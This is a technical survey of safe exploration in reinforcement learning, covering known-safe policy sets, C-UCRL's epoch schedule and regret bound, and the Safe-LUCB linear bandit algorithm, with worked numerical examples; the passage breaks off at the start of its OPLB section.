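# Safe exploration with sets of known-safe policies updated in epochs

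## What it means to explore only among policies known to be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. The learner aims to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible. To do so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose effects it does not yet know. This is harmless in a video game, but with a power grid or a walking robot, one bad trial may break something expensive or hurt someone. Safe exploration is the study of learners that keep harm within a limit while they learn, as well as afterward.

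One family of methods restricts the learner to a known-safe set, which contains the policies it can show to be safe from an assumption or from the data so far. The learner runs these policies to collect data, uses the data to show that more policies are safe, and adds those to the set. The methods differ in how they prove a policy safe and in when they update the set. Some keep the set fixed for a period called an epoch and then update it, while others recompute it at every step.

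### Rewards, costs and a limit

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number to each step, the cost, and a limit on it. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, use the version with long-run averages. Write J(π) for the average reward per step under policy π and C(π) for the average cost per step. The problem is then:

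maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. Their running example is a rover on Mars. Its engineers know roughly how it moves, but nobody knows in advance which places are worth visiting and which are dangerous. Other authors add up the cost over an episode, a run of fixed length that ends with a reset, or discount later costs.

If the learner knew all the probabilities, rewards and costs, it could solve the problem as a linear program. The unknowns are y(s,a), the share of time the learner spends in state s taking action a. These shares must add up to one, the flow into each state must equal the flow out of it, and the cost weighted by the shares must not exceed d. Dividing y(s,a) by the total share of state s gives the probability of action a in that state. Without a cost limit, some deterministic policy is always among the best. With one, the best policy may well be random,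 because one deterministic policy can exceed the limit while another stays below it, and a mixture of the two can meet it exactly.

### Why ordinary exploration breaks the limit

Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning that the learner acts on the most favourable model that still fits the data. It then either earns a high reward or collects data that correct the model. This is a problem under a cost limit, because the most favourable model also has low costs. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, point out that a policy can respect the limit in the optimistic model and exceed it in the real environment. In their comparison of algorithms, the total excess cost of the purely optimistic ones grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as does the reward they lose.

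Methods that improve a policy by small gradient steps have the same problem. As Zheng and Ratliff note, a learner without a model finds out what is unsafe by trial and error. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize many algorithms for constrained problems for being safe only once they have converged.

The remedy has to begin before the first action. At that point the learner has no data, so whatever it does first it does on trust. Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed without prior knowledge, since nothing could certify any policy. That knowledge comes in several forms:

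- A baseline policy, which someone assumes to be safe before learning starts and which is usually far from the best. Bura and colleagues assume that the learner also knows the baseline's expected cost.
- A bound on the unknown quantities. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, assume a known maximum size for the unknown parameter vector, and from it they work out a small set of actions that are safe whatever the vector is. Where the learner chooses single decisions or parameters in this way, the initial known-safe set goes by the name of safe seed.
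- A set of plausible models. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, take for instance a simulator with a bounded error, together with a cautious policy that is safe in every model within the bound.

A learner can do without a known safe policy only if its designers tolerate some harm. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) assume that a safe policy exists, but not that the learner knows one. Their algorithm violates the safety limit during learning, but they prove that the total violation grows no faster than about the square root of the number of episodes.

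### Pessimism about costs, optimism about rewards

Data can't determine a mean cost exactly, but they can give confidence bounds, which contain the true value with a stated probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N independent samples with values between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). For a given probability, the width of the confidence interval is therefore proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data.

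A policy belongs to the known-safe set if its expected cost stays under the limit even when every unknown cost takes its worst plausible value, the upper end of its interval. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) define the set this way in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* for bandits, which are decision problems with no changing state. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the set is safe in every round, where δ is a small number the designer picks.

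The set of known-safe policies can grow because policies have parts in common. The cost of a policy is a weighted sum of the costs of state-action pairs, so samples gathered under the baseline also narrow the bounds for every other policy that uses the same pairs. In linear bandits, the actions share one unknown parameter vector. For problems with continuous inputs, *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) explains that many algorithms assume a limit on how fast safety can change with distance, so if a point is safe by a wide margin, nearby points are safe too. If policies have nothing in common, data about one give no information about another, and the set cannot grow.

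Pessimism makes the state-action pairs with the fewest samples look the most costly, so a purely pessimistic learner avoids the pairs it would learn most from. Learners therefore usually use the worst plausible costs to decide which policies they may run, and the best plausible rewards to choose among those policies.

### An example with two options

An invented problem has a single state and two options. Option A has mean reward 0.9 and mean cost 0.6. Option B has mean reward 0.5 and mean cost 0.2. The limit on expected cost is 0.5.

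A policy here is the probability p of picking A. Its expected cost is 0.2 + 0.4p and its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.4p. The cost reaches the limit at p = 0.75, so the best safe policy picks A three times in four and has an expected reward of 0.8 per step.

Now let the learner know the costs only up to a width w on each, and suppose for simplicity that its estimates happen to equal the true means. The pessimistic cost of the mixture is 0.2 + 0.4p + w. It stays within the limit as long as

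p ≤ (0.3 − w) / 0.4.

Compared with the best mixture, the learner gives up w/0.4 of probability on A, and each unit of that probability is worth 0.4 in reward. The reward lost per step is therefore exactly w. (Optimism about rewards changes nothing here, since equal widths leave A ahead of B.) With w equal to the square root of 10/(2N), where N is the number of samples of each option, the figures are these:

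| Samples per option | Width w | Highest certified p | Reward per step | Reward lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.725 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The learner never certifies the best mixture as safe, because that mixture's true cost equals the limit and any uncertainty pushes its pessimistic cost estimate over. With the same 500 samples, a learner that used optimistic cost estimates would allow p up to (0.3 + w)/0.4, which is 1, so it would pick A all the time at a true cost of 0.6. It would exceed the limit by w, while the pessimistic learner loses w in reward.

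The first row of the table shows that the even mixture, p = 0.5, can be certified only once w has fallen to 0.1, even though its true cost is 0.4 and it is safe. Until then, its safety has to be assumed. If the learner gathers its first 500 samples of each option by running the even mixture, it relies on that assumption for about 1,000 steps, and by the end it has certified only the policy it was already running. B alone can be certified after 56 samples of each option, but running B alone yields no data about A.

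Knowing one cost exactly would help the learner a good deal. If it knows that B costs 0.2 and that no cost can exceed 1, it may pick A with probability 0.375 before seeing any samples, since 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5. This is possible because B has a safety margin of 0.3, the distance between its expected cost and the limit. The even mixture has a margin of only 0.1.

With the constant 10, each bound has about one chance in 11,000 of failing, but that figure applies to only one mean at one time. A guarantee that covers all means at all times needs a wider interval. In the formula of Zheng and Ratliff with δ = 0.05, a number near 30 replaces the 10, and certifying the even mixture takes nearly 1,500 samples of each option. They also simulated a two-option problem with the same best mixture and the same even baseline. On average, their learner's share of the costlier option stayed below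 0.75 throughout, as it should.

### Three meanings of "safe"

In the example, the best "safe" policy spends three quarters of its time on an option whose mean cost is over the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on the definition of "safe", and authors use at least three definitions.

In a constrained Markov decision process, a policy is safe if its expected cost stays under a limit. This definition suits quantities where low values can offset high ones, such as radiated power or brake wear. It suits disasters badly. *SteinGate* (2026), which deals with rare but severe costs, objects that a policy can meet the limit on average even if a few runs are catastrophic, as long as enough others are harmless. A limit on the long-run average cost is weaker still, because a single crash, however bad, adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps.

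Vignola and colleagues explain that "with high probability" in the theorems refers to the learning process, and in particular to whether the confidence bounds hold. When they hold, every policy the learner runs has an expected cost within the limit, but the cost of an individual run may still exceed it.

Under the **no-unsafe-state** condition, the whole path must stay inside a set of safe states, usually with probability at least 1 − δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply this condition but is not equivalent to it. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and the expected total cost is at most δ, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is also at most δ. But a policy that enters one with probability δ and stays for ten steps satisfies the condition while having an expected total cost of 10δ,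 which exceeds the limit.

The step-wise limits of Zuo and colleagues are close to this meaning. They cap the mean cost of each decision, so a low-cost step cannot offset a high-cost one, and they count an action as safe only if every state it may lead to still has a safe action. The safe actions can be found by working backwards from the last step. Such a rule would exclude option A, and the best reward in the example would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. One reason Pacchiano and colleagues give for limiting the expected cost of the policy, rather than that of the chosen action, is that this looser rule allows a higher reward.

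One meaning of safe is that a policy avoids traps, which are states from which the learner can never recover the long-term value it has lost. Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, showed the danger in a small grid world. Each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent sees only the heights of neighbouring squares. It can drop down any cliff but cannot climb more than one level at a time. A standard explorer, attracted by unseen squares, jumped into places it could not leave. Their own explorer made a move only if the map known so far guaranteed a way back. Moves that it ruled out at first became available as the map filled in, so it too had a known-safe set that expanded.

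A cost limit does not rule out traps, because a rover stuck at the bottom of a pit may incur no cost from then on. A learner in an unknown environment also cannot avoid every trap without outside help, so some designs give it an advisor to ask.

Most regret theorems in this field define safety in terms of expected cost, partly because this keeps the problem linear. Anyone who applies such a theorem to a machine that can kill should know that the definition was chosen partly for mathematical convenience.

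### Regret

Regret measures how much reward the learner loses through caution. If π* is the best safe policy and π_t is the policy run at step t, the regret after T steps is the sum of J(π*) − J(π_t) over those steps. Because the comparison is with the best safe policy rather than the best policy overall, regret counts only the reward lost because the learner does not yet know where the safety limit lies, not the reward given up by obeying it. Safety is a condition on every π_t rather than a term in the sum. Wendl and colleagues see this difference as the crux of safe exploration, since poor reward is tolerable during learning but an unsafe policy is not.

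Researchers want regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. In the example, a learner that never leaves the even mixture loses 0.1 per step, or 10,000 over 100,000 steps. A learner that recomputes its bound at every step gives each option at least a quarter of its steps, which keeps w below roughly the square root of 20/t. Its total loss is then at most about 2,800. This limit grows as √T, a rate that recurs in the theory, so four times as many steps double it.

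The minimum loss depends on the prior knowledge. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study problems in which the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes and the expected cost must stay within the limit in every episode. Let d now be the baseline's margin and ρ the largest margin that any policy attains, which are 0.1 and 0.3 in the example. They prove that every safe algorithm has regret of order at least √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) on some problem, and they give an algorithm that achieves this up to logarithmic factors. A baseline with a small margin thus adds a fixed amount of regret at the start, but it need not slow learning permanently.

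### Three update schedules

The update schedule is the rule that says when the learner recomputes its known-safe set.

With **one switch**, the learner explores inside a fixed set for a while and then changes its behavior once. After the switch it may commit to a single policy, as in explore-then-commit methods, or start updating the set, as in the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, which first picks random actions from the safe seed. The switch is hard to time. Suppose the learner in the example explores with the even mixture and then commits to the best mixture it can certify. Over a run of 100,000 steps, it loses about 5,200 if it switches after 4,000 steps, 3,800 after 20,000, and 5,700 after 50,000. The best time to switch depends on the length of the run, so the learner must know that length in advance. Algorithms that don't need to know it are called anytime algorithms.

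With **repeated epochs**, the learner holds the set fixed, collects data, updates the set, and starts again. Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, C-UCRL, works this way and starts each epoch by running the baseline policy for a while. (They call epochs "episodes".) The learner can act on new data without waiting for one decisive moment, and between updates it runs a single policy that someone could inspect.

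With a **continuous** schedule, the learner recomputes the set before every decision, as Pacchiano and colleagues do in each round of their bandit problem. When learning proceeds in episodes, the nearest equivalent is to update before each episode, as the algorithm of Bura and colleagues does. This could equally be described as using epochs of one episode. The learner uses new samples right away, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every update. For Pacchiano and colleagues, the hard part of that problem is computing the safe set.

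## C-UCRL: a safe baseline run at the start of every epoch

C-UCRL (constrained upper confidence reinforcement learning) is probably the simplest algorithm with repeated epochs. Zheng and Ratliff built it by adding cost limits to UCRL2, a standard optimistic learner for Markov decision processes. In each epoch, the learner runs a baseline policy to collect data, then runs the most promising policy it can certify as safe from the data so far.

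### What the learner knows before it starts

The environment has S states and A actions. Whenever the learner takes action a in state s, it receives a reward and m costs, all random numbers between 0 and 1. The learner doesn't know their means, which depend only on s and a. Each cost i has a limit d_i.

The learner is given the exact transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), so it can calculate how often any policy will visit each state, and its only errors are in its estimates of the rewards and costs. If the transitions were unknown too, it also could not calculate exactly how much time a policy spends in dangerous states. Zheng and Ratliff leave that case open and suggest that a different approach may suit it better.

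The learner also starts with a baseline policy π₀ that respects every limit and keeps visiting every state-action pair. The baseline spends a share y₀(s,a) of its time in state s taking action a, and the analysis needs a number ρ > 0 such that y₀(s,a) ≥ ρ for every pair. Zheng and Ratliff get this bound by assuming that the Markov chain under the baseline is irreducible and aperiodic, which means roughly that it can get from any state to any other and doesn't move in a fixed rhythm. For a chain over states, this guarantees that the baseline visits every state but not that it tries every action there, so it must also pick every action with positive probability in every state.

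### One epoch, step by step

Let t_k be the step at which epoch k begins, and let δ be the failure probability the designer accepts. Epoch k then proceeds as follows.

1. The learner runs the baseline for h steps, where h is the same in every epoch.
2. For every pair it computes the average reward r̂(s,a) and the average costs ĉ_i(s,a). It uses all the data so far, including the data from policies it learned earlier. N_k(s,a) is the number of samples of the pair.
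3. It computes a confidence width for every pair,

   ε_k(s,a) = √( log( SA(m+1)π²t_k³ / 3δ ) / (2·max{1, N_k(s,a)}) ),

   where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. It adds this width to the average reward and to each average cost, and caps the results at 1. This gives an optimistic reward r̃(s,a) and pessimistic costs c̃_i(s,a).
4. It solves a linear program over the shares y(s,a):

   maximise Σ r̃(s,a)·y(s,a)

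   subject to Σ_a y(s′,a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a)·y(s,a) for every state s′,

   Σ y(s,a) = 1 and y(s,a) ≥ 0,

Σ c̃_i(s,a)·y(s,a) ≤ d_i for every cost i.
5. It converts the shares into a policy π̃_k and runs that policy unchanged for (k − 1)h steps.

The constraints in the fourth step define the known-safe set for the epoch. Because shares cannot be negative, the upper end of each cost interval is the worst case for every policy, so one linear program covers all plausible costs.

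Epoch k lasts kh steps, and the learner runs the baseline for the first h. The baseline therefore fills the first epoch, half of the second and a tenth of the tenth. After K epochs the learner has taken T = hK(K + 1)/2 steps, hK of them with the baseline. If h = 1,000, then 31 epochs take 496,000 steps. The learner runs the baseline for 31,000 of them and 30 learned policies for the rest.

### Why the policies are safe

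Zheng and Ratliff call an algorithm δ-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs has a long-run average cost within the limits. The proof for C-UCRL is short. Suppose that every true mean lies within its confidence interval throughout the run. Then the true cost c̄_i(s,a) of each pair is at most c̃_i(s,a), and so

C_i(π̃_k) = Σ c̄_i(s,a)·y(s,a) ≤ Σ c̃_i(s,a)·y(s,a) ≤ d_i.

The last inequality is a constraint of the linear program. The baseline phases are safe by assumption.

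It remains to show that the intervals all hold with probability at least 1 − δ. For one mean, one sample count and one time t, Hoeffding's inequality gives a failure probability of at most 6δ / (SA(m+1)π²t³). There are up to t possible sample counts, SA pairs, and m + 1 quantities per pair, so the chance of any failure at time t is at most 6δ/(π²t²). The sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, which brings the total to δ. (Strictly, the width should use the step at which the learner computes it rather than t_k, because the counts include the h baseline steps that come after t_k. This makes a real difference only in the early epochs.)

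The sum runs over every time t, not only the epoch starts, so a learner that recomputed its set at every step with the same widths would have equally reliable confidence bounds. C-UCRL uses epochs to reserve time for the baseline and to reduce the number of linear programs to about √(2T/h) over T steps.

### Where the regret bound comes from

The reward that the learner loses in epoch k, compared with the best safe policy π*, has a part for each phase:

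Δ_k = h·[J(π*) − J(π₀)] + (k − 1)h·[J(π*) − J(π̃_k)].

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the baseline phases together cost at most hK.

For the learned policies, think of the cost limit as a budget. Suppose that the best safe policy earns α more than the baseline per step and costs β more. Moving from the baseline toward the best policy then buys α/β of reward for each unit of cost. Pessimism makes the best policy look too expensive, so the learner has to back off toward the baseline until the pessimistic cost fits the budget, and it gives up reward at the same rate. Errors in the rewards cost it a little more. Zheng and Ratliff obtain

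J(π*) − J(π̃_k) ≤ 2(2mα/β + 1) · Σ ε_k(s,a),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. The constant is generous. In the two-option example the bound comes to twelve times the width w, while the calculation with exact estimates gave a loss of w.

The widths shrink because each baseline phase visits every pair roughly ρh times or more. Before epoch k, the learner has at least (k − 1)ζ samples of each pair, where ζ is somewhat below ρh, so the widths are at most of order 1/√k, up to logarithms. The learner runs π̃_k for (k − 1)h steps, so it loses reward of order h√k in epoch k, and of order hK^(3/2) over all K epochs. Since T is about hK²/2, K is about √(2T/h), so the total loss is of order T^(3/4). The baseline phases add only order √T.

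The full regret bound is O(T^(3/4)·√log(T/δ)), multiplied by about mSA when the size of the problem is included. Under this bound, a run sixteen times as long may lose eight times as much reward in total, which halves the average loss per step. Later algorithms achieve regret of order √T, which would cut the average loss to a quarter. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, presents one of these algorithms, which also relies on a known, strictly safe policy. Part of the gap between T^(3/4) and √T is due to C-UCRL's epoch lengths, because their linear growth makes one of the bound's two terms much larger than the other.

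### The bound counts only the baseline's data

Another part of the gap comes from the proof, which bounds N_k(s,a) from below using only the visits made during baseline phases, even though the algorithm computes its averages from all its data. By epoch k the baseline has run for kh steps and the learned policies for about hk²/2, so in a long run the proof leaves out nearly all the data.

If every learned policy instead spent at least a fixed share of its steps on every pair, N_k(s,a) would grow like k² rather than k, and the widths would shrink like 1/k. The loss in each epoch would then stay roughly constant, so the total would be of order K, or √T.

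The two-option example behaves like this because the learned mixtures always pick both options fairly often. The following figures use h = 1,000 and 14 epochs (105,000 steps), and again assume that the estimates equal the true means and that the constant in the width is 10. If the learner used only baseline data, its learned policy would lose about 180 units of reward in epoch 5 and 350 in epoch 14. With all the data, it loses about 120 and 130. Over the whole run, the learned policies lose about 3,040 with only baseline data and 1,550 with all the data. The baseline phases lose another 1,400 in both cases.

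So T^(3/4) is an upper bound that Zheng and Ratliff could prove, and C-UCRL may do better, though it won't necessarily achieve √T in every problem. The linear program may leave out a pair whose pessimistic cost is high, and then only the baseline collects data on it. If the best policy depends on such pairs, the slow rate at which the baseline samples them could limit learning.

That is also why the baseline has to visit everything. By contrast, CUCRL2, the algorithm in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), runs a baseline in some epochs and an optimistic policy in others. The usual regret analysis applies to its optimistic epochs, and the baseline's data only make some confidence intervals shrink faster.

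### A condition printed the wrong way round

The regret theorem has a condition that cannot be right as printed. The number ζ in the sample count is

ζ = ρh − √( 72ξρh · log(φSAK/δ) ).

Here ξ is the baseline's mixing time, roughly the number of steps before its starting state stops mattering, and φ measures how far the starting distribution is from the long-run one. The square root allows for the baseline visiting a pair less often than expected. The proof requires this allowance to be at most half of ρh.

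The theorem assumes that δ ≤ φSAK·exp(−ρh/(288ξ)). Taking logarithms shows that the square root is then at least ρh/2, so ζ is at most ρh/2 and may be negative, in which case the sample count guarantees nothing. A few lines later, the proof uses the opposite inequality, ζ ≥ ρh/2. The conference version, Zheng and Ratliff (2020), *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning with Known Dynamics*, has the same condition.

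Reversing the inequality repairs the proof. The condition then becomes

h ≥ (288ξ/ρ) · log(φSAK/δ),

which makes sense: the baseline phase must be long compared with the mixing time, and longer still if the baseline rarely visits some pair. As printed, the theorem would instead favour short baseline phases. The safety proof doesn't use this condition at all, so the error affects only regret.

The corrected condition depends on the number of epochs K, so a designer who wants the theorem to apply must choose h with a maximum run length in mind, even though the algorithm itself runs without knowing T. The constants are also large. The shares of the SA pairs add up to 1, so ρ is at most 1/(SA). On an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, 288/ρ is therefore at least 73,728, and this is then multiplied by the mixing time and the logarithm. Nobody would run a baseline for that long before every update,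 so in practice the theorem describes growth rates and gives little help in choosing h.

### What the experiments found

Zheng and Ratliff's two-armed bandit simulation is a weak test of safety. The average share of the costlier arm stayed below 0.75 over the whole run, but the policy in a single epoch could still have gone above that figure.

The second problem has three states, and in each state the learner can stay or move on to the next. Staying has zero reward and zero cost. The three moves have mean rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0 and mean costs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and the limit on average cost is 0.2. The baseline moves with probability 0.2, and δ is set to 0.1.

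For comparison they ran a version of UCRL2 that has no cost limit and treats r − λc as its reward, where λ is a fixed price per unit of cost. This version, RS-UCRL2 (RS for risk-sensitive), went wrong on either side of λ = 2. At 1.9 it moved all the time and broke the limit. At 2.1 it stayed in one state forever and earned nothing. C-UCRL kept within the limit throughout and converged to a random mixture of staying and moving. Worked out from the means, the long-run figures for these policies are:

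| Policy | Chance of moving | Reward per step | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| RS-UCRL2, λ = 1.9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| RS-UCRL2, λ = 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best safe policy, which C-UCRL approaches | 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The critical value of λ is 2 because a full round through the three states earns a reward of 1.8 and incurs a cost of 0.9. Moving is therefore better when λ is below 2, and staying put is better when λ is above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture of the two has the same combined reward, so maximizing that reward does not single out the mixture that meets the limit, and tuning λ more finely would not help.

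The regret plots for this problem cover about 300,000 steps. With this baseline, ρ is 1/15, so for 30 epochs the corrected condition would require h to be at least about 32,000, even if the baseline mixed in a single step. With h that large, 30 epochs would take about 15 million steps. C-UCRL therefore learned well in a setting the regret theorem does not cover.

In a small grid world loosely based on the rover problem, the best policy again divides its time between a short, risky route and a longer, safe one. RS-UCRL2 settled on one route or the other, while C-UCRL learned to mix them. In a larger grid, RS-UCRL2 could stay within the limit if λ was set cautiously enough, but it lost much more reward than C-UCRL.

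These experiments compare two ways of handling costs and provide little evidence about the update schedule. In the pseudocode, RS-UCRL2 uses the same epochs as C-UCRL, with the same baseline phase of h steps followed by (k − 1)h steps of a fixed policy. None of the experiments changes the epoch length or updates the set more often.

In an independent comparison three years later, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2023) tested C-UCRL against their own algorithm, which samples a plausible model at the start of each epoch and follows the best policy for it. They had to adapt C-UCRL to unknown transitions, so its safety proof no longer applied. On two rover grids, their algorithm lost less reward than C-UCRL and exceeded the limits about as little. On a third grid, where exploration is costly, C-UCRL was among the algorithms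 whose regret grew almost in proportion to time. However, their algorithm has a weaker safety guarantee, because they prove a bound of order √T for both lost reward and excess cost, whereas the theory of C-UCRL allows no policy over the limit.

### What the guarantee leaves out

At the start of a run, the linear program may have no solution. With few samples, all the pessimistic costs are close to 1, and no policy can then meet a limit below 1. Zheng and Ratliff suggest extending the first baseline phase until the learner can certify the baseline itself from data. How long this takes depends on the baseline's safety margin g. If the estimates are accurate, it takes roughly

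L·(Σ√y₀(s,a))² / (2g²)

steps, where L is the logarithm in the confidence width. In the three-state problem g is 0.14, and the wait is about 4,300 steps. Halving the margin would make it about four times as long.

They say that the baseline, once certified, stays in the set in all later epochs, but this is guaranteed only with a small change to the algorithm. An estimate can rise as new data arrive, and the logarithm in the width grows with time, particularly between the first epoch, where t_k is 1, and the second. A policy's pessimistic cost can therefore rise enough to remove the policy from the set. If the learner kept the lowest upper bound computed so far for each cost, the set could only grow. The safety proof would still hold, since it assumes that all the bounds are valid at all times.

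A harder problem is that the guarantee concerns long-run averages, while the learner runs each policy for a limited time. When it switches from the baseline to π̃_k, it starts in whatever state the baseline reached, and the first steps may cost more than the average. The proof ignores these transitions. Long epochs limit their effect by making switches rare. If the extra cost after each switch is bounded, the total extra cost grows with the number of switches, which is of order √T, so its contribution to the average cost goes to zero as T grows. This argument would not work for a learner that changed its policy at every step, because it would never run one policy long enough for the policy's long-run average to be a good guide to the actual cost.

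A policy's long-run average cost can depend on where it starts. Suppose there are two rooms and the limit on average cost is 0.5. Each step spent staying in the first room has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, each step spent staying in the second has a reward of 0.1 and no cost, and walking between them has no reward or cost. The linear program assigns half the time to each room and none to walking, so the resulting policy stays put in both rooms. A learner in the first room then incurs a cost of 1 at every step, twice the limit, for the rest of the epoch. The proof of safety therefore requires every learned policy to reach the same long-run shares from any starting state. Zheng and Ratliff state a condition of this kind only for the baseline.

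*Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) imposes a stricter limit, requiring the average cost to stay within the budget at every point during the run, not just in the long run. A learner under this limit has to track its total cost so far. C-UCRL doesn't, so after a series of unluckily high costs it becomes more cautious only to the extent that the new data raise its cost estimates.

Zheng and Ratliff also leave open how to choose the baseline, which they call central to the algorithm. The choice was easy in their examples, where the baseline could pick both arms equally often or stay put most of the time. It is harder in a real application because policies that people trust usually avoid dangerous places, while a C-UCRL baseline has to enter them repeatedly, often enough to supply data but rarely enough to keep the average cost under the limit. For example, the baseline for a rover near a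 cliff would have to include driving toward the edge.

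## Safe-LUCB and OPLB: two schedules for the same linear bandit problem

C-UCRL repeatedly runs its baseline policy to collect data, and its regret bound of order T^(3/4) reflects this. The linear bandit is a simpler setting for asking whether a safe learner needs such forced exploration. Safe-LUCB (safe linear upper confidence bound), by Amani and colleagues, plays random actions from a fixed safe seed set before it starts to enlarge its known-safe set. OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit), by Pacchiano and colleagues, recomputes its known-safe set from the first round onward, without forced exploration.

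### The problem and the confidence ellipsoid

In each round the learner picks an action x, a vector of d numbers. The mean reward is θ·x, where the vector θ is unknown. The mean cost is also linear in x and must not exceed a known limit.

The learner estimates θ by least squares; call the estimate θ̂. It also keeps a matrix A, which is κI plus the sum of xxᵀ over all past actions, where κ is a small positive constant. A records how strongly the learner has tried each direction. Both algorithms use the same confidence set, an ellipsoid around θ̂:

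√((v − θ̂)·A(v − θ̂)) ≤ β_t, with β_t = R·√(d·log((1 + (t − 1)L²/κ)/δ)) + S√κ.

Here R is the scale of the noise, L the maximum length of an action, and S a known bound on the length of θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ in every round. The mean reward of x then lies within w(x) = β_t·√(x·A⁻¹x) of its estimate.

The two problems differ in several ways that affect the regret:

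| | Safe-LUCB | OPLB |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | One vector θ; the cost is θ·Bx, with B a known matrix | Separate vectors for reward and cost |
| Feedback | Reward only | Reward and cost |
| What must be safe | The mean cost of every action | The mean cost of every policy, averaged over its random choice of action |
| Known beforehand | The bound S, which yields a safe seed around zero | One safe action and its cost |

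Amani and colleagues have in mind systems such as power grids, where the operating limits depend on the demand the operator is trying to manage. They minimise losses, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.

### Safe-LUCB: explore first, then expand

For the first T′ rounds, Safe-LUCB picks random actions from the safe seed, which contains the actions with |Bx| ≤ c/S, where c is the cost limit. After that, it does two things in every round:

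1. It computes the known-safe set, which contains every action with θ̂·Bx + w(Bx) ≤ c.
2. It picks the action in this set with the highest optimistic reward, θ̂·x + w(x).

The usual analysis of optimistic learners requires the chosen action's estimated value to be at least as good as the best action's true value. This can fail here because the best safe action x* may lie outside the known-safe set. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety". The first phase limits this loss by playing random actions that cover every direction, so the uncertainty falls as 1/√T′ in all of them.

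The required length of this phase depends on the slack of the best action, Δ = c − θ·Bx*. If Δ is positive, x* enters the known-safe set once w(Bx*) falls to Δ/2. This takes on the order of log T/Δ² rounds, after which the regret of safety is zero and the total regret is of order √T·log T. The constants still matter, because in two dimensions, with B the identity, L = S = κ = 1, R = 0.1, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a slack of 0.1 requires about 15,000 rounds of random exploration in a run of 100,000. Amani and colleagues note that intersecting each confidence region with all the earlier ones, so that the known-safe set can only grow, would make the required length independent of T.

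If Δ is zero, any uncertainty at all keeps x* out of the set. The learner has to stop short of it by an amount of order 1/√T′, and it loses that much in every later round. Without constants and logarithms, the total loss is

T′ + T/√T′.

The two terms balance when T′ is of order T^(2/3), so the regret bound of Safe-LUCB in this case is of order T^(2/3)·log T. In a run of a million rounds, for instance, 10,000 rounds of exploration are followed by a loss of about 10,000. If the first phase lasted only order log T rounds, the bound would grow almost in proportion to T.

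Amani and colleagues describe zero slack as the worst case, but in their setting it is the normal one. The set of possible actions is convex and the reward is linear, so if the best safe action has slack, it is also the best action overall. The faster rate thus applies only when the safety limit does not restrict the best choice. (With a finite list of actions, the best safe one can have slack even though the limit rules out a better one.)

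The learner also has to know the slack Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, to choose the shorter first phase. Amani and colleagues propose a variant, GSLUCB, which estimates a lower bound on Δ during the first phase and ends the phase as soon as the estimate is high enough. GSLUCB did better in a simulation with positive Δ, but they give no separate regret analysis for it, and the bound can be hard to compute. In another of their simulations, regret grew much faster without the first phase.

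### Whether T^(2/3) can be improved

Amani and colleagues leave this question open. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) reports that a modified version of its algorithm achieves regret of order √T·log T in Amani and colleagues' setting. A small example suggests that this bound cannot hold for every matrix B when the slack is zero.

Suppose an action has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and B swaps them. The reward is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and the cost is θ₂x₁ + θ₁x₂. If θ = (0.6, 0.3) and the limit is 0.45, the best safe action is (1, 0.25). Repeating it reveals θ₁ + 0.25θ₂, but the learner never observes its cost, 0.25θ₁ + θ₂. A slightly different θ would give this action the same reward but push its cost over the limit by ε.

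To rule out that other θ, the learner must try actions away from the best one, at a total loss of order 1/ε². If it doesn't, it must stay about ε short of the best action in all T rounds. Its loss is therefore at least the smaller of 1/ε² and εT, up to constants. Both equal T^(2/3) when ε = T^(−1/3). A rate of √T would need a further condition, such as slack in the safety constraint at the best action or a B that leaves directions unchanged.

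So the long first phase comes from the problem itself and not only from a weakness in the proof, because the learner can run a good action and learn nothing about whether that action is safe.

### OPLB: extra optimism instead of forced exploration

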